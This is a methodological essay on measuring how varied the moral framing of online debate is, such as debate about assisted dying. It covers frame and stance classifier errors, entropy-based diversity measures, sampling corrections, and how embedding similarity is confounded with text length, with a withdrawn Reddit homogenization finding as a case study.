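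A classifier trained on one platform can perform much worse on another. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), F1 for one moral foundation fell from 0.58 to 0.08 when a classifier trained on tweets labelled Reddit comments. Someone who used it to compare the two platforms might conclude that Reddit users hardly ever raise that moral concern. The loss is sometimes smaller. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) report an F1 for care on Reddit of 0.62 for a classifier trained on tweets and 0.71 for one trained on Reddit comments.

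Scores also depend on what counts as the right answer when annotators disagree. *The Moral Gap* counted a foundation as present if any annotator had marked it, and by that standard Claude Sonnet 4 missed 54 percent of loyalty cases and 70 percent of sanctity cases on Reddit. A month later, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), by the same two researchers, reported misses of only 9 and 8 percent for the same model on the same collection. It used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and infer the most probable correct label. It also included the LLM as an extra annotator, so the LLM's own labels helped determine the labels it was scored against. The change of standard probably explains much of the gap between the papers.

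### Why accurate labels can give inaccurate proportions

A study of framing diversity needs to know what share of comments uses each frame. Even a detector that labels 90 percent of comments correctly can get that share wrong.

| | Labelled personal choice | Labelled suffering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really personal choice | 790 | 10 | 800 |
| Really suffering | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

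Suffering accounts for 20 percent of the comments, but the detector reports 12 percent, because it makes far more mistakes in one direction than in the other. A worse detector, with 100 mistakes in each direction, would be only 80 percent accurate but would report exactly 20 percent. In general:

measured share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The false-positive rate is the share of comments without the frame that the detector marks as having it. In the table, recall is 110/200 and the false-positive rate is 10/800, so the share of all comments marked as having the frame is 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.0125 × 0.80 = 0.12.

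Errors that cancel out in one year may not cancel out in the next. A detector with 50 mistakes in each direction would also report the correct 20 percent for these comments, with a recall of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.0625. If the true share of comments with the suffering frame rose to 50 percent the following year and those rates stayed the same, the detector would report 41 percent, missing almost a third of the increase.

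In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Claude found 91.3 percent of the Reddit comments that appealed to loyalty, with a false-positive rate of 19.5 percent. Human annotators found only 47.6 percent on average, but their false-positive rate was 5.4 percent. If 10 percent of comments appealed to loyalty, Claude would label about 27 percent as doing so, and the average annotator just under 10 percent. Claude would miss far fewer of these comments than the average annotator, but it would greatly overestimate how common they are.

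A classifier can miss a rare frame entirely even when its overall accuracy is high. The one in *Finding frames with BERT* had an accuracy of 0.98 in cross-validation, which tests a model on portions of the data held back from training, but it identified none of the 14 paragraphs about morality. It assigned most of them to other frames, such as conflict and human interest.

Adjusting the threshold can help a detector find rare categories, but it may also fix in advance the proportion of texts labeled positive. On one dataset, Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the highest-scoring 5 percent of texts counted as positive, because most of the moral categories were known to be rare. That is reasonable for finding examples, but applying the same rule separately to two years of forum comments would label 5 percent positive in each year, however much the debate had changed.

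If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the table, (0.12 − 0.0125) / (0.55 − 0.0125) gives 0.20, the correct figure. But both rates have to come from hand-labelled comments like those in the study. Rates measured on tweets may not hold on Reddit, or on tweets a year later, so researchers need a hand-labelled random sample from each platform and period they compare.

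## Calculating framing diversity while holding stance fixed

Once every comment has a frame label, a researcher can calculate how varied the framing is. But if supporters and opponents of assisted dying favour different frames, that figure can change when one side posts more, even if nobody changes how they frame the issue. The researcher therefore also needs a stance label for each comment, and a way to measure variety among comments on the same side.

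### Stance labels that don't come from the frame

Coders need to use one wording of the proposition for the whole corpus, because someone who is against "the law should allow assisted dying" is probably for "the ban should stay". The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) mentions a fourth label besides for, against and neutral, called "query", for a text that asks about the subject without taking a position. Coders also need a rule for "neutral", which could otherwise cover a writer who is undecided, one who sees merit on both sides and one who has gone off topic.

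Automated stance labels can make stance and frame appear related even when they are independent. People on opposite sides of a moral question tend to use different words, so a classifier can get many labels right by learning which words go with which side. Those words often indicate the frame as well, so the classifier may in effect infer the stance from the frame.

*Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (Reuver, Verberne and colleagues, 2021) reports signs of this reliance on vocabulary. The researchers trained BERT on arguments about seven controversial topics and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each topic. The average F1 was 0.62, but it was 0.53 for abortion, where the model labelled 44 percent of the arguments in favour as against and only 33 percent correctly. The researchers also trained a simpler classifier, based on word frequencies, on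 the abortion arguments alone. Its strongest signs of opposition included "babies", "life" and "conception", while "mother" and "reproductive" pointed to support.

Some of BERT's mistakes came from labelling the stance on one part of an argument as the stance on the proposition. Opponents of the death penalty write that innocent people will die, and the model sometimes labelled such sentences as support for the death penalty. A classifier for assisted dying could similarly mislabel a comment from a believer who wants to let "a sacred life close in peace". If it labelled every comment containing "sacred" as against, only opponents would appear to use the sanctity frame.

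LLMs label stance better than older specialised models, according to *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), but researchers have done little to check those labels for bias. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes two known biases. An LLM may mistake negative emotion for opposition, or its labels may lean in one direction for a particular person or policy. To check whether labelling errors vary by frame, people can label the stance of a random sample from each frame and compare the model's accuracy across frames. The sample should include enough unusual pairings of frame and stance, such as supporters who use a religious frame, to test whether the model labels them correctly. Another option is to have the model classify whether two arguments about the same topic are on the same side. Reuver and colleagues note that this makes a model less dependent on each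 side's vocabulary.

### Labels with more than one dimension

A scale from strongly against to strongly for is more informative than three labels, but it still leaves out the reasons. Draws, Inel and colleagues (2022) proposed a two-part label that includes them in *Comprehensive viewpoint representations for a deeper understanding of user interactions*. Draws, Roy and colleagues (2023) used it to score web searches in *Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results*. The label combines a stance from −3 to 3 with whichever of Baden and Springer's seven logics of evaluation the page uses, such as moral or economic. A page that strongly supports school uniforms because they improve grades gets a different label from one that mildly supports them because pupils like them.

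Six experts labelled the pages. After they discussed a trial set of 30 and revised their labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.90 for stance but ranged from 0.36 to 0.86 for the logics. As with the climate memes, reasons were harder to label than positions.

To score the variety of reasons in a list of search results, Draws and colleagues grouped the pages by stance. Within each group they measured how far the logics were from an even spread, and they averaged the results across groups. A score of 0 meant every logic was equally common within each stance, and 1 meant each stance had a single logic. They repeated this for the top result, the top two and so on, giving more weight to the top of the list because users look there most. A forum study could use the same approach without the ranking.

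Draws and colleagues applied this score to 30 lists of search results on atheism, intellectual property and school uniforms. Logics were somewhat more evenly spread than stances, and pages about uniforms tended to offer the widest range of reasons. They then merged the score with two scores for stance balance. The merged score is convenient for ranking search engines, but readers can't tell from it whether a poor result comes from lopsided stances or repetitive reasons.

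Perspectivized stance vectors go further by recording a separate stance on each of many concepts within an issue. Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues (2025), in *From Argumentation to Deliberation*, illustrate them with two arguments about banning hunting. One writer supports hunting for food, sustainability and eating meat, but opposes trophy hunting. The other supports sustainability, opposes both kinds of hunting and takes no position on eating meat. With 1 for support, −1 for opposition and 0 for neutral, the vectors are as follows:

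| | Hunting for food | Sustainability | Trophy hunting | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second writer | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The two disagree about hunting for food but agree about trophy hunting and sustainability, which might give them a basis for compromise. In a larger set of arguments about hunting, the researchers found that people on both sides condemned poaching, while supporters of hunting differed over control and pleasure.

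To build the vectors, Plenz and colleagues match each argument to concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. They calculate how much more often one side raises each concept than the other does, and keep the concepts with the biggest differences in each direction. GPT-4o then labels the stance of each argument on each concept. Its average F1 was only 0.50, and it often labelled neutral stances as negative.

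The vectors suit Plenz and colleagues' aim of locating conflict and common ground, but they would need changes to measure framing diversity. The selection step favours concepts that divide the sides, so a concept that both sides raise equally often may drop out. A framing study would have to choose its concepts without looking at stance. It would also need accurate neutral labels, because a neutral label often means that a concept plays no part in the argument. If a model mislabels such concepts as negative, the argument will seem to raise more considerations than it does.

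*How Different, or Different How?* (Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel, 2026) found that viewpoints at the same point on a stance scale often differed in substance, which a single scale misses. The experiment used a dialogue system that showed people viewpoints on hunting other than their own. Two versions of the system chose from 364 viewpoints by the same rule, but one used a five-point stance scale and the other used vectors with five concepts. Each concept could have three stances, which made 15 concept-stance pairs. Participants saw an average of 13.7 of these pairs in the vector version and 11.0 in the scale version. The broader exposure didn't clearly help the 63 participants reconstruct a viewpoint afterwards, though the study was small.

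### Counting frames by stance

A two-part label is enough to make a table of frames by stance. *PAKT* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2024) includes one for 409 arguments from a debating website about whether to ban hunting, with 46 percent for a ban and 54 percent against. It uses the general frames of the Media Frames Corpus. The frame detector was weak, with an F1 of 0.40 on 99 hand-checked arguments, so the table's details are uncertain.

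Two sides can also use the same frame differently. In American news about abortion, *Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (2020) found a frame called "women freedom" on both the left and the right. It appeared alongside reproductive rights and health care on the left, and alongside the sanctity of life on the right, where it was apparently a claim to rebut. Counting each frame separately would make this look like common ground, so it helps to check which frames occur together on each side.

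The calculations below use three invented corpora about assisted dying. Each has 100 comments for legalisation and 100 against, and each comment has one frame.

| Corpus and stance | Suffering | Personal choice | Sanctity of life | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A, against | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| B, for | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| B, against | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| C, for | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
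| C, against | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In corpus A, both sides use every frame equally often. In corpus B, both sides talk mostly about personal choice. In corpus C, supporters talk only about suffering and opponents talk only about the sanctity of life.

### Entropy and the effective number of frames

Entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about the frame of a randomly chosen comment. If F stands for the frame and p(f) for the share of comments with frame f, then:

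H(F) = −Σ p(f) log₂ p(f)

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for every frame. Frames with no comments contribute nothing. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Corpus A has four equally common frames, so its entropy is 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify a comment's frame. In corpus B, the 85 percent frame contributes 0.85 × 0.234, or 0.20 bits, and each of the three 5 percent frames contributes 0.05 × 4.32, or 0.22 bits. The total is about 0.85 bits.

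Bits are hard to interpret, because they are logarithms. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns them into an effective number of frames:

effective number of frames = 2^H(F)

This gives an effective number of 4 for corpus A and 1.8 for corpus B, so corpus B is about as varied as a corpus with slightly fewer than two equally common frames. In the earlier example, where 97 of 100 comments are about personal choice and three other frames are used once each, the effective number is only 1.2.

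Ecologists use the same formula, called Hill-Shannon diversity, to measure the variety of species. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied it to factual claims generated by 27 LLMs. They chose it over a simple count of different claims, which ignores how common each one is, and over entropy, which doesn't allow meaningful comparisons of size. A corpus with an effective number of 16 frames is four times as diverse as one with 4, but its entropy is only twice as large (4 bits versus 2). *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (2016) also converted entropy to an effective number, to compare the vocabulary of tweets using #BlackLivesMatter with that of tweets using #AllLivesMatter.

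To hold stance fixed, the researcher calculates the entropy of frames separately for each stance and takes an average, weighted by each stance's share of the comments. This is the conditional entropy of frame given stance:

H(F|S) = Σ p(s) H(F|S = s)

It is the uncertainty about a comment's frame that remains once its stance is known. In corpus C nothing remains, because every supporter talks about suffering and every opponent about sanctity. The difference between the overall and conditional entropies is called mutual information. It measures how much the stance reveals about the frame:

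I(F;S) = Σ p(f,s) log₂ [p(f,s) / (p(f) p(s))]

Here p(f,s) is the share of all comments that have both frame f and stance s. If frame and stance are unrelated, that share equals p(f) × p(s), the logarithm is zero and so is the mutual information. Because p(f,s) / p(s) is the share of frame f among comments with stance s, the fraction compares how common a frame is on one side with how common it is overall. Averaging the logarithms over all comments gives H(F) − H(F|S), and therefore:

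H(F) = H(F|S) + I(F;S)

Overall framing diversity thus splits into variety within stances and differences between them. The three corpora come out as follows.

| Corpus | Overall entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | Effective frames overall | Effective frames within stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

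B has slightly lower overall entropy than C, but C has much lower conditional entropy. Both rankings are correct, because overall entropy measures the variety of frames across both sides and conditional entropy measures it within each side. Someone who reads both sides will meet two frames equally often in C but mostly one in B. Someone who reads only supporters will find a little variety in B and none in C.

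None of the three values can describe a corpus on its own. An overall entropy of 1 bit could come from C or from a debate in which each side splits evenly between the suffering and choice frames. A conditional entropy of zero could come from C or from a debate in which everybody uses the same frame. Mutual information is zero in both A and B, although A has more than twice as many effective frames as B. Reporting any two of the values is enough, because the third can be calculated from them.

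These formulas can also compare periods. If a researcher replaces stance with year, mutual information measures how much the mix of frames has changed. *Framing Matters* (2018) used a related calculation on words to search for the phrases that best distinguished two sets of news articles. The mix of frames can change without becoming less varied. If every text frames the question around suffering in one year and around personal choice in a later year, the mix has changed completely, but the effective number of frames is one in both years.

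### Errors in stance labels and shifts in opinion

Two stance classifiers that are each right 80 percent of the time can distort these figures in opposite directions. Suppose one tends to label comments about suffering and choice as supporting, and comments about sanctity and protection as opposing. In corpus A, 100 of the 200 comments don't fit that pattern, and the classifier mislabels 40 of them. This makes the frames seem related to stance, raising mutual information from 0 to 0.12 bits and lowering the effective number of frames within stances from 4 to about 3.7. The stance totals don't reveal the errors, because the split between for and against stays at 50/50.

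The other classifier makes its mistakes at random. In corpus C it mislabels 20 supporters as opponents and 20 opponents as supporters. Each side then appears to contain 80 comments with one frame and 20 with another, so conditional entropy rises from 0 to 0.72 bits. That is close to the 0.85 bits in corpus B, even though nobody in C shares a frame with the other side. Random errors can therefore nearly erase the distinction that the conditional measure is supposed to make.

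Even with perfect labels, a shift in opinion changes the overall entropy. Suppose corpus C has 180 supporters and 20 opponents the following year, and each side keeps its own frame. Overall entropy falls from 1 to 0.47 bits, and the effective number of frames falls from 2 to 1.4. Conditional entropy correctly stays at zero, since framing within each side has not changed.

Conditional entropy can also change when only opinion has shifted, because it weights each side by its size. If supporters use all four frames equally and opponents use one, conditional entropy is 1 bit when the sides are the same size and 1.6 bits when supporters make up 80 percent. To avoid this, a researcher can use the same weights in both periods, such as the stance shares from the first period. Draws and colleagues gave every stance category equal weight, which has the same advantage but lets a handful of pages count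 as much as a large group. Any average should appear alongside the figures for each side, since an average of 1 bit can result when one side has four effective frames and the other has one.

The stance scale should also stay the same. For the same comments, splitting "for" into "strongly for" and "mildly for" can lower conditional entropy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. A study with seven stance categories will therefore tend to find less variety within stances than one with two.

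### Small samples

Small samples usually make framing look less varied than it is. If a researcher draws only two comments from each side of corpus A, the two from one side have the same frame a quarter of the time, which gives an entropy of 0 bits, and different frames the rest of the time, which gives 1 bit. Conditional entropy in such samples therefore averages 0.75 bits, though the true value is 2 bits.

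In larger samples the shortfall is roughly (K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where K is the number of frames in use, N is the number of comments and ln 2 is about 0.69. With 100 comments, half on each side, and 15 frames in use, overall entropy will be about 0.10 bits too low on average. Conditional entropy will be about 0.20 bits too low, because each side has only 50 comments. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it will be about 0.10 bits too high, even if frame and stance are unrelated. A researcher can estimate this false signal by shuffling the stance labels among the comments many times and recalculating mutual information each time.

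The shortfall matters most when one year has far more comments than another. Rarefaction deals with this by drawing random samples of equal size from each group, calculating the diversity of each sample and averaging the results. Suppose the first year has 900 supporters and 300 opponents, and the second has 400 and 200. The researcher could repeatedly draw 200 comments from each of the four groups, which would also give the two stances equal weight in both years.

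Equal sample sizes don't always make a comparison fair. Wright and colleagues point out that a sample may capture nearly everything in a repetitive source but only the commoner items in a varied one. The varied source then looks less varied than it is, and the gap between the two shrinks. Their solution is to equalise coverage, which is the estimated chance that the next item will belong to a category already in the sample:

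coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × [(n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here n is the number of items, f₁ is the number of categories that appear once and f₂ is the number that appear twice. A sample of 100 items with ten categories that appear once and five that appear twice has a coverage of about 0.90. Wright and colleagues reduced each model's sample to the lowest coverage that any model achieved on that topic. With a short, fixed list of frames, a few hundred comments usually bring coverage close to 1, so equal sample sizes are enough. Coverage matters more for open-ended categories, such as individual arguments, because new ones keep appearing.

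Bootstrap intervals show how much a result might vary by chance. The researcher draws comments at random from the original sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is the same size, then calculates its diversity. After repeating this perhaps a thousand times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. When comparing years, the researcher should calculate the interval for the difference in diversity between them.

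Comments in the same thread influence one another, so it is safer for each bootstrap sample to draw whole threads, or all the comments by one author. Otherwise eighty replies about one news story would count as eighty independent pieces of evidence. Wright and colleagues calculated their intervals across 155 topics, which suits conclusions about how models behave in general. A study of a single moral question can't do this, and its intervals don't apply to other questions. Bootstrap samples also tend to miss some rare frames, which can make the interval too low, and bootstrapping doesn't correct mistakes in the labels.

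### Comments with several frames

The entropy formula assumes that each comment has one frame, but many comments have more. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, assigned each article only its primary frame. This is simple, but it discards secondary frames, and the choice of primary frame may be unreliable. Their classifier was 67 percent accurate on American news and 53 percent accurate on Portuguese news, where it was particularly weak on morality and fairness.

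*PAKT* counted each argument once for every frame it used. This keeps the secondary frames but gives wordy comments more influence. Dividing each comment's weight equally among its frames removes that advantage. A comment with two frames then adds half to each.

Even then, the total can miss an important kind of convergence. Suppose that in the first year, 100 comments each use one of the four frames, with 25 comments per frame. In the second year, each of the 100 comments uses all four. Each frame has a 25 percent share in both years, so the effective number stays at 4. But in the second year every comment raises the same considerations, as might happen if everyone used a model that offered the same set of paragraphs.

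To detect this, the researcher can treat each combination of frames as a separate category. The effective number of combinations falls from 4 to 1, while the average number of frames per comment rises from 1 to 4. Reporting both shows that individual comments have become broader and the collection more uniform.

The number of possible frame combinations grows quickly, from 15 with four frames to 16,383 with 14, and most will never appear in a corpus of ordinary size. *Understanding Divergent Framing of the Supreme Court Controversies* (2023) represented Reddit comments and news headlines as lists of 14 yes-or-no answers, one for each frame, and grouped similar lists together. Grouping keeps the number of categories manageable, but the diversity figure then depends on how many groups the researcher chooses. Researchers can instead calculate a separate yes-or-no entropy for each frame, which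 shows which frames have become rare or nearly universal but ignores how they combine.

### Changes in topic

A forum's framing may seem to narrow because its users have shifted their attention between questions. Suppose one proposition concerns terminally ill adults, and 80 percent of comments on it are about suffering and 20 percent about protection. Another concerns people with severe mental illness, and the percentages are reversed. Each debate has 1.6 effective frames. If each proposition gets half the comments, the combined corpus has 2.0 effective frames. If 90 percent of comments the next year are about terminal illness, the combined figure falls to 1.8, although the mix of frames within each debate is the same.

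The solution is to calculate conditional entropy separately for each proposition and combine the results with fixed weights. The propositions have to be separated anyway, because "for" means something different in each. A topic that appears in only one period can't be compared across periods, so it has to be left out or reported separately.

In *PAKT*, Plenz and colleagues compared the frames of left-wing and right-wing users across 140 issues, then used a simpler check to test whether the two groups were merely discussing different subjects. The groups' participation in each category of issues differed by at most about 3 percentage points, so subject matter probably didn't explain much of the difference in framing. But the groups could still have preferred different issues within a category. Comparing them issue by issue would settle this if there were enough data, but only 17 authors on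 the hunting question had stated their ideology.

Topics can also be too narrow. If a researcher treats "pressure from relatives" and "pain at the end of life" as separate topics, the topics will largely coincide with the protection and suffering frames. The adjustment will then remove most of the variation the researcher wants to measure. Grouping texts by the stated proposition usually works better, because people can frame the same proposition in different ways.

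### When framing changes stance

All these calculations hold stance constant, which is reasonable if people choose a position and then look for ways to present it. But framing can also change positions, as the AIDS surveys that Entman cites suggest.

In the earlier account of corpus C, the stance mix changed from 100 comments on each side to 180 supporting and 20 opposing, and this changed the mix of frames. But the same numbers would result if 80 opponents began to see assisted dying as a question of suffering and changed their minds because of it. The loss of variety would then be a real effect of the new framing. Conditional entropy would be zero in both years, so a study that relied on it would miss that effect.

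Conditioning on stance can also make framing diversity appear to rise when nobody has changed frames. Suppose 100 supporters talk about suffering and 100 opponents talk about sanctity. An LLM then persuades 50 of the opponents that reverence for life is compatible with legalisation. They change sides but still talk about sanctity. Overall entropy stays at 1 bit, but supporters now use two frames, so the effective number of frames within stances rises from 1 to 1.6. Someone who looked only at that figure might conclude that the LLM had given people new ways of thinking about the issue.

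A researcher can avoid both problems by grouping people by the position they held before using the LLM. In an experiment, participants can state their position at the start, or the researcher can assign them a side to argue. On a forum, the researcher may be able to use an author's earlier comments, if the author said enough about the same proposition. If no earlier position is available, the researcher should report the stance shares with the overall and conditional entropies, and treat a drop in overall entropy as a possible effect of framing even when conditional entropy has not changed.

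## Word-overlap and embedding measures, and their confusion with text length

Frame labels take time to produce and check, so many researchers skip them and calculate how similar the texts are instead. Software can do this for millions of comments without a codebook, often producing one similarity score per forum per month. That score may rise only because people used similar words, discussed the same news or wrote comments of a different length, even if they didn't start to think more alike.

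### Five measures on a pair of comments

The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "Life is life" has two different words out of three, so its ratio is 0.67.

Shared n-grams are sequences of n words that occur in more than one text.

The compression ratio is a collection's original size divided by its compressed size. Programs such as gzip replace a repeated string with a short pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive collections shrink more and score higher. Some papers, including *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), invert the ratio, so a higher score in them means more varied text.

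Mean pairwise cosine uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents texts. For two embeddings x and y:

cosine = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers average it over all pairs of texts.

Friedman and Dieng introduced the Vendi score in *The Vendi Score* (2022) to turn such similarities into an effective number of different texts. For n texts, the similarities form an n × n matrix. Dividing it by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues, written λ, add up to 1, and the score treats them like the shares in an entropy calculation:

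Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

For two texts with cosine s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains that the score runs from 1, when all texts are identical, to n, when they are completely dissimilar.

The table applies the measures to pairs of invented comments. The first comment in each pair is "The law should let her choose", which supports assisted dying and uses the personal-choice frame.

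| What differs | Second comment | Type-token ratio | Shared two-word phrases | Compression ratio | Cosine | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The law should let her choose. | 0.50 | 5 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stance | The law should not let her choose. | 0.54 | 4 | 1.73 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| Frame | The law should spare her pain. | 0.67 | 2 | 1.36 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| Wording | Patients deserve the final say. | 0.91 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.97 |

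To keep the arithmetic simple, the cosines and Vendi scores use word counts instead of embeddings, and the compressor only replaces repeats of five or more characters with a two-character pointer.

All five measures change least when the stance is reversed and most when only the wording differs. The frame row falls in between because "The law should spare her pain" happens to keep four of the original six words. "Nobody deserves such agony" would have kept none, although it also supports the law on grounds of suffering. Phrase length matters too, because the word "not" breaks up every four-word phrase that the first two comments would otherwise share. When measured by four-word phrases, a change of stance therefore looks as big as a complete rewrite.

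### What embeddings pick up in arguments

An embedding model detects many paraphrases, so it would usually give the last pair a higher cosine than word counts do. It is much worse at detecting a reversal of stance. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports that a widely used model, all-mpnet-base-v2, gives "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real" a cosine of 0.9. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long, nearly identical sentences had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

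Word-overlap and embedding measures don't reliably ignore stance, as a measure of framing should. In one dataset used by *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020), 60 percent of the claims on one side of a debate about trade unions mentioned "collective bargaining" and none on the other side did, so a similarity score would partly separate the two sides. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) found that people on deliberation platforms were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were close to their own, but it points out that closeness can also come from a shared topic, wording, style or emotional tone.

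Training can make a model more sensitive to the reasoning in an argument. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) trained a model on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which annotators rated as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. The correlation between the model's scores and the annotators' ratings was about 7 points lower on a topic left out of training than on topics included in it. Even a model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would combine claim and reason in one score, so it could rate opposing arguments as dissimilar even if both were about personal choice.

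### A false finding on Reddit

In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressives had not. Three months later, a new version of the paper, *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026), withdrew that finding.

The data were 6.06 million comments posted between 2019 and 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Liu sorted users into right and left by the political labels they displayed. The original analysis embedded each comment by averaging its DeBERTa token embeddings, then calculated the mean pairwise cosine similarity for each group and month. Among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives, this figure had been falling, but after ChatGPT appeared it rose 0.0081 above its earlier trend. The change among left-wing users of r/AskALiberal was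 much smaller. This contrast persisted in several statistical designs, but all of them used the same similarity scores, so they couldn't reveal a fault in the scores.

The average length of right-wing users' comments in r/AskConservatives fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped falling. To test whether this could explain the result, Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to different lengths. The mean cosine was 0.904 when they kept the first 10 words and 0.968 when they kept 150. This difference was eight times the reported break, even though the commenters and topics were the same at each length.

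Liu and Shu also ran a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group or month. This preserved each month's mix of lengths but scrambled its topics, authors and politics. In the real sample, the post-ChatGPT shift was 0.0089 larger on the right than on the left. The placebo produced an average gap of 0.0072, or 81 percent of the real one. Because short comments may differ from long ones in content, the placebo may have preserved some content along with length. Liu and Shu therefore cut comments from a single pool to match each group's monthly lengths, which gave every group the same content on average. Differences in length still reproduced 78 percent of the gap.

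For the corrected analysis, Liu switched to all-mpnet-base-v2 and compared comments only with others of similar length. The shift among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, with a 95 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.48. An effect as large as the original is therefore unlikely.

The corrected gap between right and left was only 0.04 standard deviations, but this is weaker evidence because Liu estimates that the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 3.5 or more. The starting date also matters. If the series starts in 2021 instead of 2019, both camps in r/AskConservatives became more alike after ChatGPT, and the left-wing users more so.

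Liu did find that the two camps' comments converged substantially before ChatGPT existed. Within each length band, Liu averaged the embeddings of each camp's comments and calculated the squared distance between the two averages. In r/AskConservatives this distance fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022. In r/AskALiberal it fell by about two-thirds over the same period, to 0.0025. After ChatGPT's release it stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal. Length can't explain the fall, because a placebo never produced a distance above 0.001. Liu didn't test what caused the fall, and the result doesn't show that the camps framed issues alike or agreed more. They may have started discussing the same subjects, or different people may have joined.

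### Why longer texts look more alike

DeBERTa's token embeddings each combine a large component common to all of them with a part that varies from token to token. Averaging the embeddings in a comment preserves the common component, while the varying parts partly cancel. The more tokens a comment has, the closer its average is to the common component, so the averages of two long comments are close to each other whatever the comments are about.

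Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive a formula for this. For unrelated texts of m and n tokens:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √[(1 + c/m)(1 + c/n)]

Here c is the squared size of a token's varying part divided by that of the common component. If c is 1, the expected cosine is 0.91 between two texts of 10 tokens and 0.99 between two texts of 150 tokens. Mitra and Kumar found the same dependence on length in random vectors that represented no language. The formula won't predict real values exactly, because it assumes that tokens vary independently and words in a comment don't. Length alone may also matter less than the formula suggests. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) found that the embeddings of longer texts bunched together more when the meaning shifted within the text than when it stayed the same.

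The size of the problem depends on the model. In the Reddit data, random pairs of comments had an average cosine of 0.92 with DeBERTa, which leaves little room for differences in content to show. The average was 0.52 with BGE and 0.11 with all-mpnet-base-v2, both of which were trained to compare sentences. That training doesn't always prevent the problem. When Liu and Shu repeated the truncation test with BGE, the mean cosine rose from 0.45 to 0.61, a larger increase than DeBERTa's. With all-mpnet-base-v2 it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

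Word-based measures are sensitive to length for a different reason. Words and phrases recur more in a longer text, so its type-token ratio tends to fall and its compression ratio tends to rise. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for news articles that averaged 452 words, but 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. When the researchers cut all the texts to the length of the shortest summary in their study, both ratios were 2.27. Cutting texts is a crude solution because it discards any later repetition, and adding a source with shorter texts means recalculating every score.

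### Correcting for length, and a correction that can backfire

Liu divided the comments into five length bands, with boundaries at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, calculated the mean cosine within each band, and averaged the five means with equal weight. A simplified example with two bands shows why this helps. Suppose pairs of short comments have a cosine of 0.88, pairs of long comments 0.97 and mixed pairs 0.92. If the share of short comments in a forum rises from 20 to 60 percent, the overall mean falls from 0.95 to 0.91, even though nothing has changed within either band. The average of the two bands is 0.925 in both cases.

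Bands don't completely remove the influence of length, because comments within a band still differ in length. Weighting the bands equally can also hide a real change. If AI assistance turned short, varied comments into long, formulaic ones, the measure would leave out the move between bands and count only any extra similarity among the long comments. It therefore helps to report each band separately, along with the change in its share of comments.

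Another common correction is to centre the embeddings by subtracting the collection's average embedding from each one, which removes the component they share. Researchers then usually rescale every embedding to the same size. After centring, DeBERTa similarity still depended on text length, but in a U shape. It was 0.34 for comments cut to 10 words, 0.03 at 40 words and 0.32 at 150.

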